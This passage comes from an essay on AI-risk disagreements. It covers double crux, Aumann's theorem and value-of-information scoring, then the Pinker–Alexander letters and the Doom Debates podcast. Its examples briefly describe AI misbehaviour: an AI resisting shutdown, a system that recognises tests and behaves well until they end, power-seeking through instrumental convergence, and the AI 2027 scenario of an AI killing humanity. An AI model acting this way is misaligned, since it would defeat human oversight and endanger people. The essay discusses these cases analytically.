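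Ana and Ben then look for cruxes separately. Ana lists what would make her less worried, Ben lists what would make him more worried, and they compare lists. If the lists don't overlap, they search together, each stating a claim and what would make them abandon it. CFAR admitted that its instructions were weakest here and that the search still involved "some form of magic". Suppose both lists include the question of whether independent testers will find by 2030 that an AI can resist shutdown.

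The fourth step is to check the if-then statement against their own reactions. Ana imagines it is 2030 and nobody has found such an AI. If she would be just as frightened as before, the question is not a crux for her, however relevant it sounded. If the question passes this check, they repeat the process one level down and ask why she expects such a finding and he doesn't. They stop when they reach something they can look up or test.

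One reader of the original description objected that if A is true exactly when B is true, B only restates A and explains nothing. That would be a problem in a proof, but it matters little in a conversation, because A and B are equivalent only given the two people's other beliefs, and B may be far easier to check.

Crux-finding requires a question that has a right answer, or that both people at least think has one. AI risk meets this condition better than many topics. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares three debates about AI, optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mainly over causal mechanisms and forecasts. The dispute over whether AI companions harm human relationships also involves definitions and values, so a single finding is less likely to settle it.

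### Aumann's agreement theorem

*Double Crux*, the CFAR handbook version of Sabien's account, labels the material preliminary and names Aumann's agreement theorem among the ideas behind it. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people with a shared prior can't hold different probabilities once those probabilities are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the numbers, both know that both know them, and so on. Davis's argument about long disagreements relies on the same theorem.

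A number game shows how this can happen. Somebody draws a number from 1 to 9 at random. Carla learns only whether it is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Dev learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or is 9. They want the probability that the number is 3 or 4, and the number is in fact 1. Carla knows that it is in 1–3, so she says one third. Dev knows that it is in 1–4, so he says one half. Carla can tell Dev's range from his answer, but she still says one third. If the number were 4, she would have known it by then and said 100%, so Dev rules out 4 and says one third as well. They now agree, without either of them telling the other what they had learned about the number.

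The proof generalises the last step. The conversation has left open a set of possibilities. If Carla's answer is common knowledge, she must give the same answer for every piece of evidence she could hold within that set, so her answer is also the probability of the event given the whole set. The same is true of Dev's answer, and since they share a prior, the two answers must be equal.

Aumann's theorem gives double crux only weak support. As Davis's readers objected, real people start from different priors. They also make mistakes and can't keep track of what everyone knows about what everyone else knows. Even for ideal reasoners, the theorem covers only their final probabilities, not the structure of their reasons. Carla and Dev reached agreement without finding a crux. Their agreement didn't make them right either, since they settled on a probability of one third for something that was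 false.

The theorem also leaves out goals. In a podcast with the finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2022), Aumann said that people disagree "because they're striving toward a different goal". Even if Ben and Ana agree on every probability, Ben might oppose a pause in AI development because he cares more about curing diseases soon, while Ana might support one because she cares more about avoiding extinction.

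### A crux in probabilities

In Sabien's original description, a belief either is a crux or isn't. Estimates of p(doom) rarely work that way, because one finding usually shifts a person's number without taking it to zero or one. It's more useful to ask how far a finding would shift it, and how likely the finding is. Write U for the catastrophe and C for a finding by 2030 that an AI can resist shutdown. Ana and Ben then give these estimates:

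| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of C | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| p(doom) now | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| p(doom) if C happens | 30% | 11% | 19 points |
| p(doom) if C doesn't happen | 10% | 1% | 9 points |

To be consistent, a person's present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. Both sets of numbers meet this condition. For Ana, 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. For Ben, 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%.

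If the testers report that an AI can resist shutdown, Ana's estimate rises by half and Ben's becomes more than five times as high, but the gap between them grows from 18 points to 19. If the deadline passes without a finding, the gap shrinks to 9 points, mostly because Ana's estimate falls. A question can therefore change both people's estimates without bringing them closer together. At least 9 points of disagreement remain whatever the testers find, so Ana and Ben must also differ about something they haven't identified yet.

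Before the answer arrives, each expects the other's p(doom) to change on average, but not their own. Ana thinks C is as likely as not, so she expects Ben to end up at 0.5 × 11% + 0.5 × 1% = 6% on average. Ben thinks C is unlikely, so he expects Ana to end up at 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12% on average. Ana therefore expects the gap to fall to 14 points, and Ben expects it to fall to 10. They would probably learn more by discussing why she says 50% and he says 10% than by arguing about what a finding would mean. If they settled on Ben's 10% and changed nothing else, Ana's p(doom) would immediately drop to 12%.

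The averaging rule also limits how open-minded a confident sceptic can claim to be. Ben, at 2%, can't consistently say that he has a one in five chance of reaching 20% by 2030. That possibility alone would add 4 points to his average, twice his present estimate. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk discovered the rule himself. He had put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred million, but said there was perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change his forecast, almost certainly upwards. He then realised that his forecast might already be too low, and decided to multiply it by ten.

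### Value of information and value of discrimination

The organisers of that project needed to rank the roughly 250 possible cruxes that they and the participants had thought of. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) scores questions on two measures. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects to learn about U from the answer. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much closer the answer is expected to bring two people's views on U.

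Both measures start from the logarithmic score, a way of grading forecasts by the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose someone holds probability q and then moves to p. If p is correct, the expected improvement in the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

K(p, q) = p · log(p / q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

VOI is the average of this improvement over the two possible answers:

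VOI = P(C) · K(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) · K(P(U | not C), P(U))

P(U | C) means the probability of U if C happens. With base-10 logarithms, a finding would be worth 0.0122 to Ana and no finding would be worth 0.0159. She thinks the two are equally likely, so her VOI is about 0.014. For Ben, a finding would be worth 0.0442 and no finding would be worth 0.0014. He gives a finding a 10% chance, so his VOI is 0.1 × 0.0442 + 0.9 × 0.0014, or about 0.0056.

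These numbers are hard to interpret alone, so Rosenberg and colleagues express a question's VOI as a percentage of the most anyone could learn, which is the VOI of an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. On that scale, the shutdown question scores 6.5% for Ana and 13% for Ben. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) writes VOI as the expected fall in a person's uncertainty about U, which is mathematically the same quantity. It uses base-2 logarithms, which would make Ana's VOI 0.047 without changing how any questions rank.

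A question can sound alarming and still have no value of information (VOI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public data set from the same project, includes a sceptic with the alias Eve, whose p(doom) was 3%. She gave a 15% chance that two things would both happen by 2030: AI would be behind most of the costliest cyberattacks, and a security breach would have killed or injured at least a hundred people. Her p(doom) if both happened was still 3%, so arguing with her about cyberattacks would not have changed her view of extinction.

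VOI also differs from the everyday idea of a crux, which is anything that would change someone's mind. A video of an AI seizing a nuclear arsenal would convince nearly every sceptic, but a sceptic who considers such a seizure almost impossible expects to learn almost nothing from waiting to see whether it happens. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags and distinguish them from the questions with the highest VOI.

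VOD requires a measure of how far apart two people are. Rosenberg and colleagues add what the first person would gain by adopting the second's view if the second is right to what the second would gain by adopting the first's view if the first is right. For two probabilities a and b, that gives:

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a)

VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they can expect once the answer is known:

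VOD = D(now) − [c · D(if C) + (1 − c) · D(if not C)]

The weight c is a compromise between the two people's estimates of C, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. Ana's odds on C are 1 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 9, so the compromise is 1 to 3, or 25%. In an example from the report, two people put the chance of catastrophe at 60% and 1% and would agree completely if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) arrived. The formula gives 0.52, the same value as in the report.

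For Ana and Ben, D is 0.196 now, 0.103 if C happens and 0.094 if it doesn't. Their VOD is 0.196 − (0.25 × 0.103 + 0.75 × 0.094), or about 0.10. Learning whether C happens should remove roughly half of their disagreement.

If C happens, D falls even though the gap in percentage points grows, because D uses logarithms, which respond to ratios. Ana's estimate is ten times Ben's today but would be less than three times his after a finding. Both measures are valid. Someone deciding how much money to spend on preventing a catastrophe will care about the gap in points, since the expected loss is proportional to the probability. The ratio may matter more to someone who wants to know whether two people have similar pictures of the world.

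In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) asked which measures of information match what the information would be worth to someone making a decision. The Kullback–Leibler divergence and the squared distance between old and new beliefs both do, but the ordinary distance does not, which is a principled reason to avoid it for VOI. The choice between the other two still matters, because Ana expects to learn two and a half times as much as Ben from the shutdown question by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and eleven times as much by squared distance.

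VOD can also be negative, in which case the question is a divergent crux. Suppose two people both put p(doom) at 10% and see an even chance that governments will take over the leading AI companies. One thinks a takeover would make AI safer, and would lower their p(doom) to 5% if it happened and raise it to 15% if it didn't. The other fears a military arms race and would do the reverse, so either answer would make them disagree. The question has a VOI of about 0.006 for each of them, slightly more than the shutdown question has for Ben, but its VOD is −0.05.

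Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each side expected the other to learn. Ana's probability for C, combined with Ben's possible updates, implies that she expects him to learn 0.023, four times what he expects to learn himself. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a large difference of this kind is an opportunity to bet. If Ana paid Ben $30 in return for his promise to pay her $100 if C happens, each would expect to gain $20.

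The precision of these scores depends on answers that people find hard to give. Participants in the project spent about ten minutes on most questions. They estimated the chance of catastrophe if C happened, and the researchers used the averaging rule to calculate the chance if C didn't happen. A small change in an answer can therefore change the score a lot. If Ben had said 12% instead of 11%, his VOI would be a fifth higher.

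People may also read the same question differently. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that, when asked to imagine that an AI has resisted shutdown, someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless test that met the criteria on a technicality. The two would then have agreed on the wording without sharing a crux, and in 2030 they would probably argue about what the result meant.

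### The objection that single cruxes are rare

The most thorough criticism of double crux appeared on LessWrong in 2017, from a writer who had worked in public health. He argued that thoughtful people seldom have cruxes on hard questions because their conclusions rest on many considerations, none of them decisive. For example, he considered the existence of evil a strong reason to doubt that God exists, but he would still doubt if someone refuted that argument, and a believer who came to accept it would probably still believe. Double cruxes should be even rarer, because both people's conclusions must depend on the same point.

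Some arithmetic supports him by showing how a person can have well-founded confidence and no crux. Suppose a woman starts at even odds on a claim and finds twelve independent pieces of evidence, each 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She ends up 99.2% confident. If she discovers that one of the twelve is worthless, her confidence falls only to 98.9%. If that piece turns out to be equally strong evidence against the claim, she is still 98.3% confident.

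The critic also proposed a test. If someone would give up a belief once he stopped believing its crux, he can't be more confident of the belief than of the crux. A man who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, and who calls the risk of a recession his crux, must be at least 90% sure that the rise would cause a recession. If he is only 60% sure, the recession is just one of his reasons. The critic offered to bet that at least a quarter of the cruxes that trained people named would fail this test. Ana's shutdown question isn't a crux in this strict sense either, because she would still be at 10% without a finding.

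His more serious worry was that the method could make people's beliefs worse. Two people who search for a single decisive point may find one, settle it and both change their minds, when their real mistake was giving that point so much weight. Their agreement would then make them more confident in a badly supported conclusion. He preferred what he had seen good philosophers do, which is for each person to name the strongest considerations on their side. They rank these by how much the conclusion depends on them and how open each person is to changing their mind. Then they work down the list, moving on when a topic stops being productive and sometimes breaking off the conversation to read a book.

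Instructors replied that cruxes are more common than this suggests. Eli Tyre, who taught double crux at CFAR, compared some disagreements to one between a person who thinks they are on Earth and another who thinks they are on the Moon. The first has many good reasons to believe that objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments, but all of them are irrelevant if the two are on the Moon. In a real conversation about open borders, one person turned out to believe that abolishing immigration limits would hardly change how many people came. The pair resolved that with statistics and a rough calculation. Arguments about AI may well contain assumptions of this kind. A sceptic who assumes that people will always be able to switch a system off can accept many of the facts that worry others and still not be concerned.

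Tyre agreed with part of the criticism. He said that people often fail to find a double crux and don't need one, because one person's crux is already useful. If only Ben can say what would change his mind, Ana knows which of her arguments are worth making. Another instructor stressed that looking for your own cruxes reverses the usual roles in an argument. Ana looks for weak points in her own view, which she knows much better than Ben's, instead of guessing at the weak points in his.

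Sabien defended double crux as a tool for beginners. He wanted a technique that an instructor could explain in an hour or less and students could practise in another, and he thought it might bring people a quarter of the way to the skill of a lifelong philosopher. He also suspected that most people hold a view almost entirely for one reason and added their other reasons later, rather than carefully weighing a dozen considerations. Looking for a crux can show these people how little support their confidence has.

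The instructors weakened their case by disagreeing about what they were teaching. Sabien said there is surprisingly often one crux, while a colleague said a typical belief has many. People should stop searching after the first crux if Sabien is right, but keep going if his colleague is. The colleague also accepted that being a crux is a matter of degree, and that calculating the value of information (VOI) would be a decent approximation. This concedes much of the critic's point, because ranking questions by VOI is close to what the critic had recommended. Such a ranking also works for Ana and Ben, who have no strict crux but can still tell that the shutdown question is worth more of their time than cyberattacks.

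The remaining dispute is mostly about teaching. For experienced people discussing AI risk, the critic has the better argument, because estimates of p(doom) usually combine views about timing, alignment, politics and how hard it would be to kill everyone. But a novice who has never asked what would change her mind probably gains more from looking for one crux than she loses by giving it too much weight. This is a guess about how people learn that only a test could confirm.

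### Tests of the method

By the time of that argument, CFAR had taught double crux to several hundred people at workshops, and to over a thousand counting short classes at conferences. The instructors' main evidence was what they had seen while teaching it. They also had one set of numbers, from a questionnaire that 124 participants filled in after a class where pairs practised for about 20 minutes with staff available to help. Forty-nine per cent said they had found a double crux, and the average rating for the value of the conversation was 7.8 out of 10.

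These figures show that people enjoyed the exercise and that about half believed it had worked, but not that it resolved disagreements better than an ordinary conversation would have. Participants who reported a double crux rated their conversation at 8.1, against 7.6 for the rest, but a pleasant conversation may also make people more likely to say they found one. Many had paid a lot to attend, and the people collecting the answers had developed the method. The critic compared CFAR's trust in such evidence with that of a chiropractor who insists he has seen his treatment work. He argued that people who teach others about bias should almost entirely discount such impressions, including their own.

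Sabien described one comparison that came closer to an experiment. At one workshop, two instructors taught double crux to half the group while he talked with the other half about how conversations go wrong and what good ones look like. The double crux group did noticeably better when the participants later tried to resolve real disagreements. However, he gave no scores, and he acknowledged that only the double crux group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions. That instruction might explain the whole difference, and people valued concrete predictions long before the term "double crux" existed.

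A better experiment would give every pair that instruction and randomly assign each pair either to look for a double crux or to rank considerations as the critic suggests. Judges who didn't know which method a pair had used could score whether each person could state the other's case, and the researchers could check later whether forecasts on questions with known answers had improved. Nobody in the LessWrong exchange produced a study like this. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project searched for cruxes for eight weeks and the two sides barely converged, but the project had no comparison group that argued another way.

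There is more controlled evidence on the narrower skill of thinking up informative questions, but it comes from AI models. Dai and colleagues took 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on world events, and gave eight models up to ten news articles on each. Each model had to propose a yes-or-no question that would be settled within a set 30-day period and would shift beliefs about the original one. Another AI system determined when and how each proposed question was settled. The researchers then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to score the change in the market's average price from the 24 hours before that moment to the 24 hours after.

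The best three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times, and the other five were indistinguishable from it. Good cruxes are evidently hard to find, although the test may underrate some of them because traders often see an answer coming, and the price may have moved days before the official result. The models' scores correlated closely with their general ability, at 0.90. Questions from the higher-scoring models also helped other forecasters predict the original outcomes more accurately on average, a benefit that CFAR's questionnaires could not have detected. The companies have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

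## The arguments for and against long and live debates

A crux is only useful if the person who holds it states it, and public debate discourages this because admitting what would change your mind shows your opponent what to attack. Some people who argue about AI risk think longer debates with more persistent questioning would solve this. Pinker, who turned down a live debate in September 2026, thinks the problem is that debates are contests.

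### How a long debate should work

A long debate gives speakers time to clarify their terms. A sceptic may take "superintelligence" to mean a machine that knows everything, while his opponent means something less extreme. In two-minute speeches, each would keep using his own definition, but in a two-hour debate they can spend ten minutes finding the mismatch and still have most of their time left.

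Another argument for long debates is that they leave time for follow-up questions. In a timed debate, a speaker can dodge a question by talking until time runs out. In a long conversation, the questioner can ask again, and after a few attempts the audience will notice the evasion. Speakers can also more easily say "I don't know", which is often the honest answer about AI but sounds like defeat in a two-minute slot.

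Several rounds of reply matter because the side that speaks last tends to look right. Pinker, for example, argues that engineers would test a system before giving it power. An opponent can answer that a capable system might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Pinker could reply that engineers can disguise their tests, and his opponent could ask how they would know that the disguise had worked. The dispute has then narrowed to whether people can build tests that a very capable AI can't recognise. An audience that heard only the first two turns would have missed that question.

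Finally, the record lets other people check each side's predictions once some of them have come true or failed.

Short debates also favour whoever makes the most claims. Suppose a speaker makes six claims in two minutes, and each takes three minutes to answer properly. An opponent with two minutes can't finish answering even one. Debaters call this a Gish gallop, after the creationist Duane Gish. In a three-hour conversation, answering all six would take 18 minutes, or a tenth of the time. But claims still take less time to make than to answer, and a speaker who needs 20 seconds for each could make 270 in an hour and a half. The right to interrupt and stay on one claim until it has been dealt with protects an opponent better than extra time does. Organisers could grant that right in a half-hour debate too, if they chose a narrow enough question.

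### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after Coxon's resignation, Scott Alexander complained on X that Pinker had spent enough time calling people worried about AI "paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against someone who would push back. Alexander, who had never debated in public before, offered to debate him "anywhere, anytime". In another post that day, he accused Pinker of making or helping to spread claims that people feared AI only because they were male, and that their unconventional lifestyles made them untrustworthy.

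Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He understood the offer as a formal debate with an audience vote and a bet on the result. He objected that such debates reduce a complicated issue to two sides, reward quips and traps, turn discussion into a struggle for dominance, and produce results that depend on who chooses to attend. Pinker had taken part in only one, alongside the science writer Matt Ridley and against the writers Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker and Ridley won, which gives the complaint some weight, because winners seldom have a motive to criticize the contest.

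Pinker also asked why two people who value bets should bet on an audience's reaction rather than on predictions they could verify. He apologised for any offence and denied ever criticising Alexander by name. But he stood by his view that most stories of AI catastrophe are preposterous, including the one about a machine that turns human bodies into paperclips.

On 6 October, Alexander (2026) agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that in-person debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He said he had proposed one because he considered Pinker's writing about AI dishonourable and wanted to put him on a stage, read Pinker's words to him and ask "Really?" after each sentence. Much of this was a joke (Alexander explained that Californian law forbade him to propose a duel), but his serious point was that a famous intellectual who repeatedly dismisses other people's fears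 should have to answer for it in front of someone who knows the subject. Pinker's objections don't defeat that argument, since a court hearing can also be hostile and theatrical and still be worth holding.

Alexander then turned to the four arguments in Pinker's letter. The first was that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied that he needed no theory of intelligence. In his view, GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and nobody has a good argument that progress will stop just short of the human level.

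He supported this with Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker and Alexander had disagreed about whether larger models would overcome simple failures, such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that addition. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

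These forecasts are a good reason to distrust Pinker's predictions about the limits of AI, but they are less relevant to his claim about experiments. A proof about fluids requires no laboratory, so a model could improve at mathematics for years and still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. Alexander also pointed out that the models that translate best tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, much as animals that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Pinker could accept this and still doubt that the pattern extends to skills that depend on slow work in the physical world.

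Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), appeared on 23 November after seven weeks and takes 52 minutes to read. It uses Alexander's "Really? Really?" as its first heading and quotes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI infects most of humanity with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker observed that Alexander and his co-authors had called 2027 their most likely year, and that it was about six weeks away. The objection is weak because 2027 was their date for the arrival of extremely capable AI, and the killing in the scenario happens in mid-2030. Pinker did mention that their median dates were later.

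Four days later, Pinker was the guest on Shermer's podcast, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). He is evidently willing to discuss AI risk aloud but objects to doing it as a contest, although an interview also means he doesn't have to face an opponent.

### Whether the letters found a crux

The most detailed outside verdict is a satire, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), which judges the two men in Rand's voice and gives Pinker the win by two and a half points to one. It finds "more evasion than quarrel", because both think AI is dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants a ban. But they agree less about a ban than this suggests, since by Robbins's own account Alexander thinks the world will need a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails.

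Robbins also describes a disagreement that may be a crux. Pinker regards AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people supply as insurance against catastrophe, while Alexander expects people to hand control over to the machines. Pinker could say whether he would worry more if companies let AI run power stations and chip factories without human staff. Alexander could say whether he would worry less if companies were still refusing to do this in ten years. If both said yes, they would have a double crux based on events that anyone could observe. Robbins does not report either man saying this or changing his mind.

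Pinker's first argument also has a discouraging history. It was the main subject of his 2022 written exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which observers mostly interpreted in line with their existing outlooks. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) sympathised with Pinker and shared his liking for explanations that describe a mechanism. Commenters under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, on a forum for alignment researchers, admired his books but thought he had missed the other side's main idea, instrumental convergence. This is the claim that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to gain power and resources, whether or not it has a lust for domination. One commenter allowed that Pinker might never have read about it. Four years later, Pinker made the same argument about intelligence,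 and Alexander quoted his 2022 forecast back at him.

The 2026 letters were clearly better than the posts that provoked them, because they gave readers arguments and forecasts with dates they could check instead of complaints about men and lifestyles. But the letters clarified the disagreement more than they narrowed it. Robbins thought the public would see "a frightened man and a calm man" and have little idea what the quarrel was about.

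### The case for Doom Debates

Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur, started the podcast Doom Debates in 2024 because he was tired of hearing prominent people dismiss AI risk without being challenged by the host. Shapira (2026), in *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, argues that society lacks "the valuable institution of debate". A few organisations, such as the Oxford Union and the Munk Debates, occasionally hold debates, but he thinks this is far too little for a question on which so many clever people disagree and everyone's life may depend. He wants a forum so prominent that leaders find it awkward to decline an invitation, and names Pinker among the guests he hopes to get. When people don't come, he sometimes records a response to what they said elsewhere.

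Shapira's method shows what a debater can do with two hours. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, he describes a "doom train" whose stops are the points at which people reject the argument for catastrophe. One guest rejects it because he doubts that anything could be much smarter than Einstein. Another thinks very intelligent machines would become moral, and a third expects engineers to solve alignment as problems arise. Shapira says that over half of what he says on the show restates the guest's view, so that the guest can correct him. Before debating the economist Robin Hanson, he practised by arguing Hanson's side against someone else.

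The train metaphor suits a guest with one decisive objection better than one with moderate doubts about every step. Suppose the argument has six steps, and a guest gives each a 70% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. She never gets off the train, yet her p(doom) is 0.7^6, or about 12%. A host who keeps asking where she gets off may conclude that she is dodging. Eneasz Brodski, who hosts another podcast, told Shapira that he was tired of hearing guests go through every stop and would prefer an episode on the one or two that matter most to them. For the guest with six moderate doubts, that would mean looking for the step where she and Shapira differ most.

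Shapira is openly partisan. His own p(doom) is about 50%, he thinks anything under 10% is "kinda crazy", and he says that on the show he asks guests why they aren't at 50% and tries to change their minds. Half of the researchers who answered the 2023 survey question gave estimates under 10%. An openly partisan host is in some ways easier to deal with than one who hides his opinion, since listeners can allow for it. A well-informed opponent may also ask harder questions than a neutral presenter would. Neutrality can also hurt a show commercially; a video maker in the audience for Shapira's talk said that her balanced videos drew less engagement.

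Shapira both argues and runs the event, which is a problem. He chooses the questions and decides when to move on, and his team spends about 12 hours editing a typical episode. He has said, half-jokingly, that he needs the whole two hours to pin down a guest's position, and that he then explains why he disagrees and the episode ends. This lets the guest give a full and fair account of her view but leaves her no time to defend it. A separate moderator or a rule that the guest speaks last would largely solve this.

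Guests almost never change their minds on the show. Shapira called it his greatest victory when one guest raised his p(doom) by five percentage points. He wishes guests would state their cruxes for him to attack instead of "ducking and weaving". He compares his role to camping in a shooting game, where a player stays in one good spot and shoots whoever comes past. Guests might reasonably hesitate to reveal a crux to someone who debates that way.

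Shapira did change his mind once, after a conversation with the computer scientist David Duvenaud. He had thought mass unemployment was not a serious problem, and came to see it as a way people might gradually lose their power. But this gave him another reason to worry, so it is weak evidence about whether he would concede a point to a sceptic.

The number a guest gives at the end of an episode is a poor measure of the show. Brodski said it took him months to give up his belief in God, and that no single conversation did it. The show is also meant to benefit its listeners, who have less pride at stake than the guest. Brodski and Shapira think the public debates between atheists and believers in the 2000s slowly changed American opinion, even though the debaters rarely changed each other's minds. Religious belief was also changing for many other reasons. If they are right, debates like these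 can persuade the public, but they would also have done so if the more entertaining side had been wrong.

The show's length helps only people who watch full episodes. Viewers watch roughly 20,000 hours a month on YouTube, an average of eight minutes for each of its 150,000 subscribers. Shapira writes in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* that donations pay for clips and TikTok videos, among other things, and a clip can leave out how a claim was defined and answered, just as a timed debate does.

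### Which faults survive in a longer or written debate

Pinker's four charges, and several others that people commonly make, have different causes, so changing the format removes some and leaves the rest.

| Fault | Main cause | In three hours of talk without a vote | In an exchange of letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sides for a complicated issue | A fixed motion and a vote | Smaller | Smaller |
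| Quips beat reasons | Short turns and a live audience | Smaller, until someone cuts clips | Remains |
| A struggle for dominance | Reputations at stake in public | Remains | Remains |
| An unrepresentative audience | People choose what to attend | Remains, but can't distort a result | Remains, and readers may see only one side |
| Nobody answers a false claim | Short turns | Much smaller | Smaller, if the other writer takes it up |
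| Evasion | Short turns | Much smaller | Returns, because a writer can skip a question |
| Nobody can look anything up | Live speech | Remains | Gone |
| Fluency passes for knowledge | Live speech | Remains | Skilled prose has the same effect |

The audience vote is the easiest part of a live debate to give up. Without it, the motion doesn't need exactly two answers, and it matters less who bought tickets. Pinker's objections to the vote would therefore be no reason to refuse a long recorded conversation with a neutral moderator. He could have proposed one, since the offer was to meet "anywhere, anytime."

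An open letter can also split people into two camps, much as a debate motion does, because readers either sign it or don't. In March 2023, one letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes how the reaction exposed a growing conflict of identity between people worried about AI's present effects on society and people worried about its future power.

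Pinker and Alexander's letters show that written debates also contain quips and attempts to dominate. Pinker dismissed Alexander's estimate of 25–30% as "moods with decimal points", and Robbins gave him a point for it. Alexander said he would impugn Pinker's honour once he had dealt with the arguments. Each also published where his own admirers would read him, Pinker in the magazine *Quillette* and Alexander on his blog. In a live debate, both audiences would at least have heard both men.

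Written debate can also contain straw men. When Alexander replied at length to the economist Tyler Cowen in 2023, Cowen called the reply "a gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said that Alexander had ignored several of his main points, including that AI was coming regardless and that China had to be considered. Cowen also complained of a negative bias in "long-worded" treatments of the subject. He could have objected within seconds in a conversation, but an omission in a long essay is hard to notice unless the reader knows the original, and many readers won't get that far. Even Shapira, who hosts two-hour debates, admits that he skips some of Alexander's longer posts.

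The best argument for the live event Alexander imagined is that, unlike in an exchange of letters, everyone can see when somebody doesn't answer. But reading someone's old statements aloud to him is a poor way to question him, because he can't check their context. Alexander's letter was a more effective way to hold Pinker to account, since it dated each forecast and linked to most of the originals. A live event would work better if the questioner sent the quotations a week in advance.

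### Whether a debate lends a view standing

Some biologists refuse to debate creationists because sharing a stage suggests that the two positions are roughly equal. Sceptics of AI catastrophe can feel the same way about debating it. After a television interview with Coxon, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse while AI was already doing harm. Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and didn't want to silence him, but he wanted journalists to separate what Coxon had seen inside the companies from speculation.

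The worry about giving the subject standing is reasonable, because doing so is one of Shapira's stated aims. He wants everyone to be expected to hold a thoughtful position on extinction from AI, ideally one that puts the chance at 1% or more. A sceptic who appears on the show helps create that expectation even if she wins the argument.

However, the argument that debating a view gives it standing was a better reason to refuse when few experts were concerned about AI risk. Grace's latest survey found that concern is widespread among AI researchers, so one more debate adds little to the view's standing. Refusing also doesn't keep a subject out of the news. Pinker declined a live debate, then discussed the scenarios in a long essay and a podcast interview. The argument is stronger against debating particular claims, such as a confident date for the end of the world, but organisers can deal with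 those by choosing a better question. People concerned about AI risk might likewise object to a debate that treats "there is nothing to worry about" as one of two equally supported options.

### Other ways to hold the argument

The Anti-Debate, whose slogan is "First Debate, Then Elevate", keeps the opening statements and rebuttals of an ordinary debate but adds a second stage, in which the organisers help the participants look for ways to combine their views. Participants have less incentive to humiliate an opponent they will soon have to work with. The format also preserves the adversarial stage in which, as Davis argued, each side has a motive to search for mistakes.

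Its weakness is that it assumes the views can be combined. Sometimes one side is wrong, and then a synthesis includes the error, as with Jade and Ruby's grey objects. The second stage would be more useful if it ended with a list of cruxes and the evidence each person would accept.

Pinker prefers bets on verifiable predictions, which would commit people more firmly than a vote does. Betting on extinction is awkward because a worried person who wins can't collect. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose the sceptic gives the worried person $100 now, and she promises to repay $120 in ten years if humanity is still here. If she puts the chance of extinction by then at 25% and he puts it at 1%, she expects to repay $90 on average and he expects to receive about $119. Ignoring interest, both think they have a good deal.

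Such a bet would settle little, though. She gave survival a 75% chance and he gave it 99%, so if everyone is alive in ten years, the result favours his view by a factor of only 1.3. Bets on nearer events would distinguish between their views faster, for example a bet on whether a company will let AI run a chip factory without human staff by 2030.

Some of the most productive arguments may happen without an audience. After writing about AI, the commentator Hanania discussed it with Pinker by email and published the exchange in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. He said that his conversations with Pinker and Hanson had shifted his views "quite a bit", which is more than Shapira can report of nearly any guest. Pinker and Hanson had an easier task because Hanania already knew them and leaned their way, but he was also free to change his mind in private and tell the public afterwards.

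## Case records of long exchanges between opponents

Some people who disagree about AI have argued for much longer than Pinker and Alexander did in their letters. The oldest well-documented exchange began in 2008, so some of its claims can now be checked against what has happened since.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on rapid self-improvement

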